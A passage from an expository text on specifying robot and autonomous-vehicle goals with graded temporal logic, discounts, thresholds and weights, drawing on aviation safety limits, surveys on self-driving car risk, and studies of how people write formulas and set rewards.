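How a rule measures violations also matters. One of Chang and colleagues' clearance rules scores a trajectory by its worst shortfall, and an alternative adds up all the shortfalls. A single shortfall of 1 metre is worse than ten of 0.2 metres by the first measure but better by the second. Switching to the sum altered only 6 preferences in their data. Changing the rule about the correct side of the road to check the car's centre instead of the whole car altered 69 and lowered agreement from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent.

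A rulebook ranks definite outcomes, but a planner has to choose between risks. If the planner compares expected violations, the gaps between violation scores matter again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A 10 per cent chance of 1,000 joules then has an expected score of 100, which is better than a certain 150 joules. Squaring the energy would rank single collisions in the same order, but the certain 150 joules would then be better, with a score of 22,500 against an expected 100,000 for the risk.

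If the planner compares only the probabilities of a collision, the slightest difference in risk overrides every lower-priority goal, and a car that is safer parked than moving never sets off. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, under which some risk of a collision is small enough to accept for the sake of arriving. People accept such a risk when they drive to work. To get the car moving, the specifier has to add a tolerance for risk or go back to weights.

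A number that only encodes an order can become cardinal by accident. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the rules that a run violates. In their four-rule example, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. For single runs, the totals respect the priorities because each weight exceeds the sum of all lower ones. Powers of 3 would give weights of 27, 9, 1 and 1 and rank single runs the same way.

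When violations are averaged over many runs, the choice of weights can change which agent looks better, even if the order of priorities stays the same. Suppose one driving agent causes a collision, the top violation, in one run out of ten, and another passes too close on the right, a bottom violation, in every run. With powers of 2, the first agent averages 0.8 and the second 1, so the first looks better. With powers of 3, the first averages 2.7 and the second still averages 1, so the first looks worse. Chang and colleagues report averages of this kind for real driving agents. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, a rule-based planner averages 0.127 and an agent trained by reinforcement learning 0.134. The priorities alone do not determine whether the planner would still have the lower average with powers of 3.

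## Where do satisfaction thresholds come from, and what do they decide?

To judge whether a driving agent is fit for the road, someone has to set a threshold for which scores are good enough. Ranking two agents by their average violations only compares them with each other. The threshold can apply to the score of each trace, to the expected score of a policy, or to the probability that a policy satisfies a formula. All three are numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

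### Three kinds of threshold

A *trace threshold* requires every run to score at least v. Almagor and colleagues use one when they check a system against discounted LTL, since they rate the system by its worst trace. An *expectation threshold* requires the average score over all runs to be at least v. Alur and colleagues maximise this average. A *probability threshold* ignores scores and requires a policy to satisfy a yes-or-no formula with at least a given probability. Almagor and colleagues distinguish this measure from their own. Under it, a value of 0.9 means that nine runs in ten satisfy the formula completely.

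This example uses the goal F_λ depot with λ = 0.9 and three routes from earlier examples. The risky route arrives at step 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never arrives, the sure route always arrives at step 10, and the ramp always arrives at step 6.

| Route | Worst trace | Expected score | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route | 0 | 0.648 | 0.8 |
| Sure route | 0.349 | 0.349 | 1 |
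| Ramp | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for scores and 0.95 for the probability of delivery, the ramp passes the expectation, probability and trace tests. If the ramp closes for repairs, the risky route passes only the expectation test and the sure route passes only the probability test, so neither passes the trace test.

A trace threshold is the strictest of the three for a single "eventually", but not for a discounted "always". With "eventually", if every run scores at least 0.5, then every run delivers and the average is at least 0.5 too. With "always" at λ = 0.99, a robot that enters the restricted area at step 500 of every run scores 0.993 each time, so it passes a trace or expectation threshold of 0.99 even though its probability of staying out of the area for good is 0.

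### A discount and a threshold make a deadline

A delivery at step n passes a trace threshold v if λ^n ≥ v. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log λ is negative, this becomes

n ≤ log v / log λ.

For λ = 0.99 and v = 0.5 the right-hand side is 68.97, and for λ = 0.9 and v = 0.00075 it is 68.3. Both specifications therefore mean "reach the depot within 68 steps". The hyperbolic discount 1/(i + 1) with a threshold of 1/69 means the same. Every discount function falls strictly with delay, so combining one with a threshold gives either a deadline or, if v is too high, a formula that nothing can satisfy.

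Half-lives, hazard rates and time consistency may be good reasons for choosing a discount, but they affect which traces pass only through the deadline. A specifier who measures how fast a medicine loses potency, sets λ to match and then enters v = 0.5 has chosen a deadline of one half-life. If she had a reason only for the half-life, she has not yet justified using it as the deadline.

Thresholds complicate the original case for discounting. Almagor and colleagues rejected deadlines for dividing the future into finitely many zones, but a threshold reintroduces such a division, with one zone for passing and one for failing. Their algorithm depends on this division to translate the formula and the threshold into an ordinary yes-or-no automaton. The automaton can be finite because the discount and the threshold together sort infinitely many possible scores into finitely many classes. Discounting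 is still useful if someone keeps the scores and compares systems that pass, but a specifier who only wants a pass-or-fail result could have written a deadline instead.

When "and" joins two discounted operators, each gets its own time limit. The loading-bay formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, under which the robot should wait but also leave soon, is an extreme case. At λ = 0.99 and v = 0.5, the robot has to leave no earlier than step 69 and no later than step 68, which is impossible, even though a specifier may see 0.5 as a modest demand. At v = 0.49, it may leave at any step from 67 to 70.

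A pair of deadlines cannot express a threshold on the average of two scores, because an early success can make up for a late one. Suppose the robot has two parcels, and the average of their discounted scores must be at least 0.5 at λ = 0.99. If the first parcel arrives at step 30, the second may arrive as late as step 133. If the first arrives at step 0, the second need not arrive at all.

The equivalence also fails for expected scores. Consider a policy that delivers one parcel in a thousand at step 1 and loses the rest. With λ = 0.9, its expected score is 0.001 · 0.9 = 0.0009, which passes the threshold of 0.00075. With λ = 0.99 and v = 0.5, it fails, because it would have to deliver more than half of its parcels at step 1 to pass. The two specifications disagree about this policy even though they agree on every trace. Values of λ and v derived from a deadline should therefore not be reused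 for a threshold on the expected score.

### What "0.99 safe" allows

For a discounted "always", a threshold sets the earliest step at which a violation is acceptable. A run whose first violation comes at step m passes if 1 − λ^m ≥ v, or

m ≥ log(1 − v) / log λ.

With λ = 0.99 and v = 0.99, this gives 458.2, so the robot may enter the restricted area from step 459 onwards, which is less than eight minutes into the run at one step per second. A safety score of at least 0.99 doesn't mean that the robot is safe 99 per cent of the time, or on 99 runs out of 100, though a warehouse manager could easily read it that way.

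Raising the threshold helps little, since v = 0.999 only moves the first acceptable violation to step 688. To cover an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, v would need about 126 nines after the decimal point. Raising λ to about 0.99984 and leaving v at 0.99 also covers the shift, but the robot may then enter the area after the shift ends. If the manager means "never", she needs the undiscounted "always", where any threshold above 0 rules out all violations.

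### Indifference above the line, and the jump at it

At λ = 0.99 and v = 0.5, deliveries at steps 1 and 68 both pass, although their scores, 0.990 and 0.505, differ by almost half the scale. A delivery at step 69 fails with a score of 0.4998, only about 0.005 lower than the score at step 68.

Some tasks do have a hard deadline. If a lorry leaves after step 68, a parcel that arrives at step 69 has missed it, and one that arrives at step 1 just waits on the loading bay. When the task has no such deadline, a robot that maximises its chance of meeting the threshold can behave oddly. It prefers a route that always takes 68 steps to one that takes 5 steps nine times out of ten and 70 steps otherwise, because the second route meets the threshold only 90 per cent of the time. Once the robot is certain to miss step 68, it has no reason to deliver the parcel at all.

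The usual remedy is to treat the threshold as a minimum and keep maximising the score above it, as Almagor and Kupferman do. Scores above the threshold then no longer count as equal, but the jump between failing and passing remains. If every run has to pass, the faster route in the last example is still ruled out, however small its chance of arriving two steps late.

### The weight inside a threshold

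When a threshold such as "at least 95 per cent of parcels must arrive" restricts what the robot can do, it implies a weight, which is how many seconds a parcel is worth. A specifier may prefer the threshold because it seems to spare them from stating that number.

In a *constrained MDP*, the goal is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a threshold. The probability that a formula holds is also an expected value, of a score that is 1 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ramp is still closed, but a route through the yard arrives at step 5 with probability 0.95 and otherwise never arrives.

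| Route | Probability of delivery | Expected score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky route | 0.80 | 0.648 |
| Yard | 0.95 | 0.561 |
| Sure route | 1.00 | 0.349 |

The robot must maximise its expected score while keeping the probability of delivery at or above a threshold, and it may choose between routes at random. If the threshold is 0.94, the robot's best policy is to take the yard 93 per cent of the time and the risky route otherwise. If it is 0.96, the best policy is to take the yard 80 per cent of the time and the sure route otherwise.

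The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the threshold into a price. Instead of enforcing the threshold, the algorithm maximises

expected score + μ · (probability of delivery − threshold),

where μ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, says how much expected score one unit of probability is worth. For a finite MDP whose goals are discounted totals or probabilities of reaching a state, linear programming duality guarantees that, if some policy meets the threshold, a suitable μ exists for which the best constrained policy also maximises this sum.

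For the robot to mix two routes, they must score equally well under the multiplier μ, which sets the weight on reliability. At a threshold of 0.94, the robot mixes the risky route and the yard, so μ = (0.648 − 0.561)/0.15 ≈ 0.58. At 0.96, it mixes the yard and the sure route, so μ = (0.561 − 0.349)/0.05 ≈ 4.25. Raising the threshold by two percentage points therefore makes the weight on reliability about seven times as large. A manager who chose 0.96 because it sounded a little safer than 0.94 probably did not intend that. At a threshold of 0.75, μ is 0 because the risky route already passes and the constraint has no effect.

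A threshold and the weight it implies are still not interchangeable. If engineers shorten the sure route to 8 steps, a threshold of 0.96 keeps the same proportion of deliveries on each route, while the implied weight falls from 4.25 to 2.61. If the weight were fixed instead, the proportion could change. At exactly the implied weight, the robot is also indifferent between the two routes, so the weight alone does not determine how often to use each. A threshold is therefore the better choice for someone who has a reason to require a particular level of reliability, and a weight is better for someone who knows how much reliability is worth.

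### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has one of the best-documented thresholds. For large aircraft, a *catastrophic failure condition*, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators translate this as a probability of the order of 10^−9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s:

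| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 10^−6 per flight hour | The regulators' view of the risk at the time |
| Share due to aircraft systems | 10 per cent | A rough estimate |
| Severe accidents due to systems | 10^−7 per flight hour | The product of the two |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | An assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10^−9 per flight hour | 10^−7 divided by 100 |

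The Concorde standard set only a combined limit of 10^−7 for all catastrophic failures. During certification, the regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), gives the same derivation, in which the number of conditions is "assumed, arbitrarily" to be about 100.

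The 10^−7 in this derivation comes from experience and from the judgement that new designs should be no worse than existing ones. The 100 lets engineers check one system without waiting for the analysis of all the others, but 50 or 200 would have done the same. The choice does affect the total. If an aircraft had a thousand independent catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, they would add up to about 10^−6 per hour, ten times the original target.

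Nobody can check the limit for a new aircraft by flying it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about which failures are independent. The FAA considers such a calculation generally insufficient by itself and adds other requirements. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. Meeting the 10^−9 limit by calculation is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to errors by crews and maintenance staff.

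The 10^−9 limit is also less sharp than it looks, because the FAA accepts a result up to three times the limit, and possibly more in individual cases, as being "on the order of" it. But the factor of three needs a justification as much as the original number did.

According to the FAA, the values are not goals for accident rates, and it has kept them because safety in service has remained acceptable. That is good evidence for the whole procedure, including its backup systems and engineering judgement, but much weaker evidence for the specific numbers. An industry that had used 3 × 10^−9 or 3 × 10^−10 with the same procedure might have had a similar record.

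The limits for less severe failures also imply rough weights. The FAA allows "hazardous" failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, at up to about 10^−7 per hour, and "major" failures, which may cause injuries, at up to about 10^−5. If the expected harm per hour is the same at each limit, a catastrophic failure is a hundred times as bad as a hazardous one and ten thousand times as bad as a major one. The FAA does not claim this and says only that more severe failures must be less likely.

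A number with such a history can later be given new justifications and new uses. The International Federation of Airworthiness observes that a life of 100 years is about 876,000 hours, which fits an objective of one fatal accident per million hours. This may help people picture the risk, but the British regulators started from accidents, and the risk a passenger should accept can't be derived from the length of a life. The Federation also reports that the European regulator plans to apply 10^−9 to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The division by 100 was meant for a typical large aircraft. If a small electric one has far fewer catastrophic failure conditions, the same limit per condition requires a lower total risk, which may be justified, but not by the Concorde calculation.

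### Asking how safe automated cars must be

Another way to get a threshold is to ask the people who will bear the risk. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each participant rated a series of risks from either self-driving or human-driven cars, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". They counted the two most favourable answers as acceptance, fitted a curve for each kind of car, and compared the risks that the same share of participants would accept. For fatal accidents, participants implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

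In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called these results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent then ran a similar survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared South Korea with China. The average ratio for fatal accidents was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both.

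The agreement on fatal accidents is impressive, but turning the ratio into a threshold requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters enormously. These are the figures for deaths per million people per year:

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Risk from human drivers that half accepted | 10 | 2.1 |
| Risk from self-driving cars that half accepted | 2.2 | 0.5 |

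In the Chinese data, the risks that participants accepted for the two kinds of car differ by a factor of 4.2. A regulator who divides the actual death rate by 4.2 gets a limit of about 45 deaths per million, while one who uses the participants' own figure gets 0.5, which is ninety times stricter. For South Korea the two limits are about 19 and 2.2. Participants rejected the risk that they already live with, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they say is acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. The ratio may be more trustworthy than the absolute figures if people understate the risk they would tolerate by the same factor for both kinds of car, but the survey does not show that they do.

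The regulator also has to decide what share of people must find a risk acceptable. Acceptance falls steadily as the logarithm of the risk rises, so the fitted curves have no jump that would mark a natural threshold. Liu and colleagues calculated acceptable risks for shares of 30 to 80 per cent, and the data give no reason to choose one half over two thirds.

In two further experiments, participants accepted less risk from a self-driving car even when told that it was exactly as safe as a human driver. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lower trust. If that is right, the ratio partly measures how people feel about a new technology and could shrink as they get used to it, but a threshold written into law would not shrink with it.

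Some researchers reject such a strict threshold. Liu and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 for considering cars only slightly safer than the average human driver, because this would save more lives. Under a threshold of four, a car three times as safe as a human driver fails outright, and if people keep driving themselves instead, the deaths it would have prevented still happen. Liu and colleagues reply that early accidents could provoke an overreaction and keep people from using the cars. Which side is right depends on how the public would respond to those accidents, which a survey about acceptable risk does not measure.

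### Leaving the threshold open

Perhaps the specifier doesn't have to choose a threshold in advance, because an algorithm could report the score and let them decide afterwards whether it is good enough. For discounted LTL, Almagor and colleagues know of no general way to compute the exact score, because a formula can have infinitely many satisfaction values. But repeating their threshold check can approximate the score as closely as anyone wants. The specifier checks whether the score is at least ½, then tries ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and after ten checks knows the score to within a thousandth. The thresholds in this search do not express what anyone considers acceptable.

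*Parameter mining* takes the number from data. The specifier writes a template such as "reach the depot within T steps", and an algorithm finds the smallest T that fits recorded runs. Suppose ten runs took 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26, 31 and 90 steps. The smallest T that fits them all is 90, but if the 90-step run was slow only because someone had left a pallet in the corridor, the specifier may prefer 31, which fits nine of the ten. By choosing between 90 and 31, she sets a probability threshold. Mining cannot recover a discount and a threshold separately, since a discount of λ = 0.99 with a threshold of v = 0.73 and a discount of λ = 0.9 with a threshold of v = 0.038 both give a limit of 31 steps.

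When a template has two open parameters, there may be no single tightest pair of values. One such template is "the robot never stays above s metres per second for longer than τ seconds". If the robot's longest stretch above 1 metre per second lasted 8 seconds, its longest above 1.5 lasted 3, and it never exceeded 2, then the (s, τ) pairs (1, 8), (1.5, 3) and (2, 0) all fit the data tightly. Someone still has to choose between a lower speed limit and a shorter time limit.

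Mined values are useful for noticing change, such as when a software update makes the robot slower than it has ever been. They are weaker as standards because they describe what the robot has done, so a fleet that has always been slow will yield a generous deadline. The 10^−6 in the aviation calculation also came from past performance, but the regulators had to add the judgement that new aircraft should do no worse, which the data could not establish.

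When the specifier has to trade one goal against another, she can look at a *Pareto curve*, which shows the policies that nobody can improve on one goal without making them worse on another. For the three routes that remain while the ramp is closed, it can even do without λ:

| Route | Parcels delivered | Steps per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Risky route | 80% | 2 |
| Yard | 95% | 5 |
| Sure route | 100% | 10 |

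The manager can see that three extra steps save fifteen parcels in a hundred, and that another five save only five more. These trade-offs are much easier to judge than a threshold of 0.96 or a multiplier of 4.25. If she picks the yard, her choice fits any multiplier between 0.58 and 4.25 at λ = 0.9, and she never has to specify one.

That is an advantage, and for a single warehouse it is probably the best way to set a threshold. But the manager still has to choose a route for the robot, and may have to choose again when the warehouse changes. A curve for two goals fits on a page, but ten goals with five levels each give almost ten million combinations.

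Regulators are in a different position, because aircraft makers need to know the limit before they design the aircraft. A manufacturer that saw the curve first could also argue for whatever threshold its product passes. Fixing the number early prevents this, even if the number is partly arbitrary.

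## Can stakeholders state these numbers reliably?

A regulator who sets a limit before anyone has designed the aircraft has to state a number, and so does anyone who writes a graded specification for a robot that doesn't exist yet. A researcher could easily test whether people can do this reliably by asking them for the λ, w and v of a formula, asking again a week later in different words, and then showing them the resulting behaviour. No published experiment appears to have done this.

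Work on weighted logics mostly doesn't ask stakeholders to state the numbers, so the evidence on whether they can do so reliably is mostly indirect. Mehdipour and colleagues introduced weights to express how important each task is to a user, but assumed that the weights were already known. Karagulle and colleagues ran a pilot study in which they fitted the weights to human subjects' choices instead of asking for them. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) asked online participants how satisfied they were with finished plans.

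### Drawing satisfaction over time

Sucker, Neubauer and Henrich (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions*. They gave people instructions such as "The assignment should start in 30 minutes!" and had them draw how satisfied they would be, from 0 to 1, with each possible starting time. Trapezoids, which rise, stay flat and then fall, fitted the drawings best. People also seemed more lenient when the requested start was further away.

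A discount function only falls, but these participants' curves rise and have a flat top. The rise is unsurprising, because the instruction names a time and starting early is not what the user asked for. The flat top matters more, because exponential discounting removes the most value in the first step of delay. These participants penalized small deviations little or not at all, like the customer whose hot meal is fine for 20 minutes. Asking such a person for a discount factor means asking for the parameter of a curve she would not have drawn. The result may not carry over to "as soon as possible", where a discount is most plausible.

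The drawings also don't show how to combine two scores, and a person can draw both curves carefully without having a view on this. Sucker and colleagues multiply the scores, so a schedule that satisfies two requests to degrees 0.9 and 0.4 ties with one that satisfies both to degree 0.6. Discounted LTL uses the minimum for "and", which makes the second schedule better.

### Can people read and write the formulas?

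Numbers are of little use if the formula around them doesn't mean what its author thinks. For example, the request-and-grant formula begins with a G. Without the G, the formula only concerns step 0, so a server that receives its first request at step 5 and never answers scores 1, whatever the weights.

Leaving out a G was the most common error that Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found when people translated English into LTL. They collected questions from 90 students in a first round, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These are the shares of wrong answers:

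| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These figures probably overstate how often people make mistakes in ordinary use, because Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had produced the most misconceptions in the first round. Some answers also followed a reasonable but unintended reading of the English. For example, "Blue will turn on" may or may not imply that the blue light is off now. Even so, writing, which specifiers have to do, was much harder than reading in every group.

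A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, broadly confirms this. Two classes of students who had been taught LTL got 21 and 25 per cent of the formulas wrong. Participants in a research symposium on finite-trace logics and some of their colleagues got 34 per cent wrong. Students who had only read a textbook chapter got 66 per cent wrong, and 63 per cent wrong after a lecture. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the gap between the taught students and the researchers may mean little.

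Some people have the newly identified misconception that X X p means "p holds at each of the next two steps", though it only concerns the second. If they extend the request-and-grant formula with a weight on X X grant, they may think the weight covers two steps when it covers one.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check a specification that someone else has written. Its 62 participants looked at positions in a simple version of capture the flag, each paired with an STL specification for the blue team. For each pair, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan that satisfied it would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn from 60 and received extra money for correct answers.

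Average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

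Writing the formulas out in English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 people in this group were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The group was small and its members rated their own familiarity (the researchers lowered some ratings), so the result suggests that experts may be overconfident but doesn't show precisely by how much.

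A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but neither version differed significantly from no active learning, so the higher average can't be credited to the teaching.

The affirmation bias is the most worrying result for graded specifications. A manager who looks at one good run and approves the formula will not notice that a late violation still scores 0.99. But none of these studies asked people to choose a number, and checking all possible plans is harder than saying what one wants. A manager might know exactly how much a locker delivery is worth and still be unable to read the formula.

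*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a query interface for laypeople. Users fill in a template from drop-down menus because the designers decided that general LTL on finite traces would be too hard to teach them. A template for graded specifications could also prevent a missing G, but users would still have to choose a value for λ.

### Discount rates depend on the question

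*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews decades of studies in which economists asked people how they value delay. The annual discount rates it lists run from −6 per cent to infinity. A negative rate means that a person prefers to wait, and an infinite rate means that no later reward can make up for the delay.

Even within one study, the answer can depend heavily on the delay in the question. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler, which the review discusses, people said how much money they would need later to give up $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The last column converts each answer to a discount factor per month:

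| Delay | Amount needed | λ per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 0.75 |
| 1 year | $50 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | $100 | 0.98 |

A specifier who asked only the first question would enter 0.75, which makes $100 in ten years worth practically nothing today. Frederick and colleagues also argue that such answers reflect not only time preference but also other things, such as doubt about whether the money will ever come. Setting λ from such an answer could therefore count the risk of failure twice.

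The analogy is weak in some respects. Unlike a parcel, money can be invested or borrowed. The delays in these experiments are months and years, whereas a robot's are seconds. A warehouse manager also sees the consequences of late parcels every day, so she may give steadier answers than Thaler's participants did. But she could easily give one λ for a delay of ten seconds and another for ten minutes, which need not be a mistake, since her losses may not be exponential.

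Experts disagree too. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the social discount rate, which governments use to compare present costs with benefits in the distant future. Their recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent a year, with a median of 2 per cent, but more than three quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and over 90 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

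That is much more agreement than the full range suggests, but a benefit in a hundred years still has a weight of about 0.37 at a rate of 1 per cent and 0.05 at 3 per cent. These rates correspond to yearly discount factors of 0.990 and 0.971. In the earlier example of the risky and the sure route, the best route changes at a factor of 0.9725, which lies between them. The experts were also judging what a society owes to its future members, so their disagreement is partly ethical and is weak evidence of how well an engineer can estimate the cost of a late parcel.

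The survey does suggest that asking for a range is better than asking for a single value. People who can't defend one value may be able to name a range they find acceptable, and an engineer can then check whether the best policy changes within it. Nobody has to choose a value if the best policy is the same across the whole range.

### Weights that ignore the range

People often state weights in forms such as "clearance is twice as important as punctuality". This has no definite meaning until someone specifies the amounts of clearance and punctuality being compared. Suppose the available routes have clearances from 0.5 to 2 metres and spare times from 6 to 20 seconds. One way to read the statement is that going from the lowest clearance to the highest is worth twice as much as going from the least spare time to the most. A metre of clearance is then worth about 18.7 seconds of spare time.

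If a new route offers 5 metres of clearance, the range of clearance triples. To keep the value of a metre the same, the manager has to raise the weight ratio from 2:1 to 6:1. If she still says "twice as important", a metre is worth only 6.2 seconds.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when attribute ranges change. An engineer who divides signal temporal logic robustness by operating bounds can make the same mistake by updating the bounds without reconsidering the weights.

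People also tend to give an attribute more total weight when it is split into parts, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) showed in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. For example, a manager might give safety and punctuality 50 points each. If the form replaces safety with distance from shelves, distance from people, and speed, she may give those three a total of 65 points. The robot would then be more cautious because of how the form was written, even though her goals hadn't changed.

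Both experiments concern models that add weighted values. An unweighted "and" gives the same score however its parts are grouped, so splitting becomes a problem only when someone assigns each part a weight.

### Consistent answers to an arbitrary start

A person may also give numbers that are consistent with each other but depend on an irrelevant starting number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the highest price they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students sensibly valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

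A specification tool that opens with λ = 0.99 and a locker weight of 0.5 might have the same effect. The manager could raise the locker weight to 0.6 and give delivery to a neighbour 0.4 because it is clearly worse. These weights would be consistent with each other, but they might both have been higher if the tool had started at 0.8. A consistency check would not reveal this. The shift would do no harm if the goal needs only the order of the weights, as with an undiscounted F over several places.

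The strength of such anchors is uncertain. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only very weak effects for common market goods and none for lotteries. Anchors may also sway a manager judging parcels less than a student pricing a keyboard, because the manager knows more about the subject. But a default in engineering software may be a stronger anchor than the digits of a social security number, because it looks like a recommendation. Giving two groups of engineers the same tool with different defaults would be an easy way to test this.

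### How people design rewards by hand

Reinforcement learning engineers already choose numbers of this kind whenever they write a reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of the practitioners surveyed had used trial and error. An engineer guesses some rewards, trains an agent, looks at the result and adjusts the rewards.

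Booth and colleagues then watched experts design rewards for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one place and water in another, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The designer chooses a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They found that designers tended to judge each situation by itself, although the agent maximises the total reward over time. A moderate reward for being hungry but not thirsty may look fair, but it can lead the agent to stay near the water. Rewards could also be *overfitted*, working well with the learning algorithm used during the design but worse with another.

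A graded specification avoids one version of the first mistake. A robot that earned a reward of 0.6 at every visit to the locker might go back and forth to collect it, whereas F(depot ∨ 0.6·locker) never scores more than 0.6 for locker visits, however many there are. But judging each event by itself can still mislead. A manager who thinks a late grant deserves ¼ may not realise that, under the G, one late grant limits the whole run to ¼. Overfitting applies more directly, particularly if someone tunes λ until training works.

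Designers can set rewards more easily by treating each environment separately. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, compared this approach with joint design. In joint design, people looked for one reward function that worked in every environment, so fixing the behaviour in one could break it in another. In independent design, they chose a reward function for each environment and an algorithm combined the results.

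The algorithm treats each choice as evidence about a true reward function with unknown parameters θ. If the designer chose parameters θ̃ in environment M, and ξ is the path that a robot would take there under θ̃, the algorithm assumes

P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; θ)).

R(ξ; θ) is the true reward of the path, and β measures how good a designer the person is. The designer is therefore likely to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in that environment, even if its numbers are wrong. Multiplying these probabilities across all the environments, and by a prior, shows which values of θ are plausible.

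Across a grid-world task and a robot-arm task, independent design took 51.4 per cent less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8 per cent less *regret*, the amount by which a path's true reward falls short of the best possible. In further tests with different sets of environments, it took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret. Independent design helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as joint design.

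For a graded specification, this suggests asking the manager about one part of the warehouse at a time, such as an aisle where only clearance and time conflict, then a loading bay where only waiting and leaving do. In the grid-world study, however, Ratner and colleagues didn't ask participants about their own preferences. They showed them a path and asked for rewards that would produce it, so that the answers could be checked. The study therefore shows that people can turn a known goal into numbers more easily in small pieces, but not that they know their own goal. Combining the manager's answers would also need a new model for formulas, because when a formula takes a minimum, the result may depend on only one of the weights.

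### Asking about concrete trade-offs

Decision analysts, who help people make choices by breaking the choices into parts, have long known about many of these problems. One of their standard remedies is *swing weighting*, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). The analyst asks people about changes over a stated range instead of importance in general.

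For the two routes above, the analyst asks the manager to imagine a route with the worst value of each measure, 0.5 metres of clearance and 6 seconds to spare. He asks which she would improve first, clearance to 2 metres or spare time to 20 seconds. If she picks clearance, that swing gets 100 points, and she says how many points the other swing deserves. If she answers 50, the weights are ⅔ for clearance and ⅓ for spare time, so a metre of clearance is worth 18.7 seconds of spare time.

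The analyst can check the stakeholder's weights with a different question, such as how many seconds she would give up for an extra half metre. Her weights imply about 9 seconds. If she says 30, at least one answer is wrong, and the two of them can discuss which. These checks catch slips and misunderstandings but miss an anchor that has shifted all the answers together.

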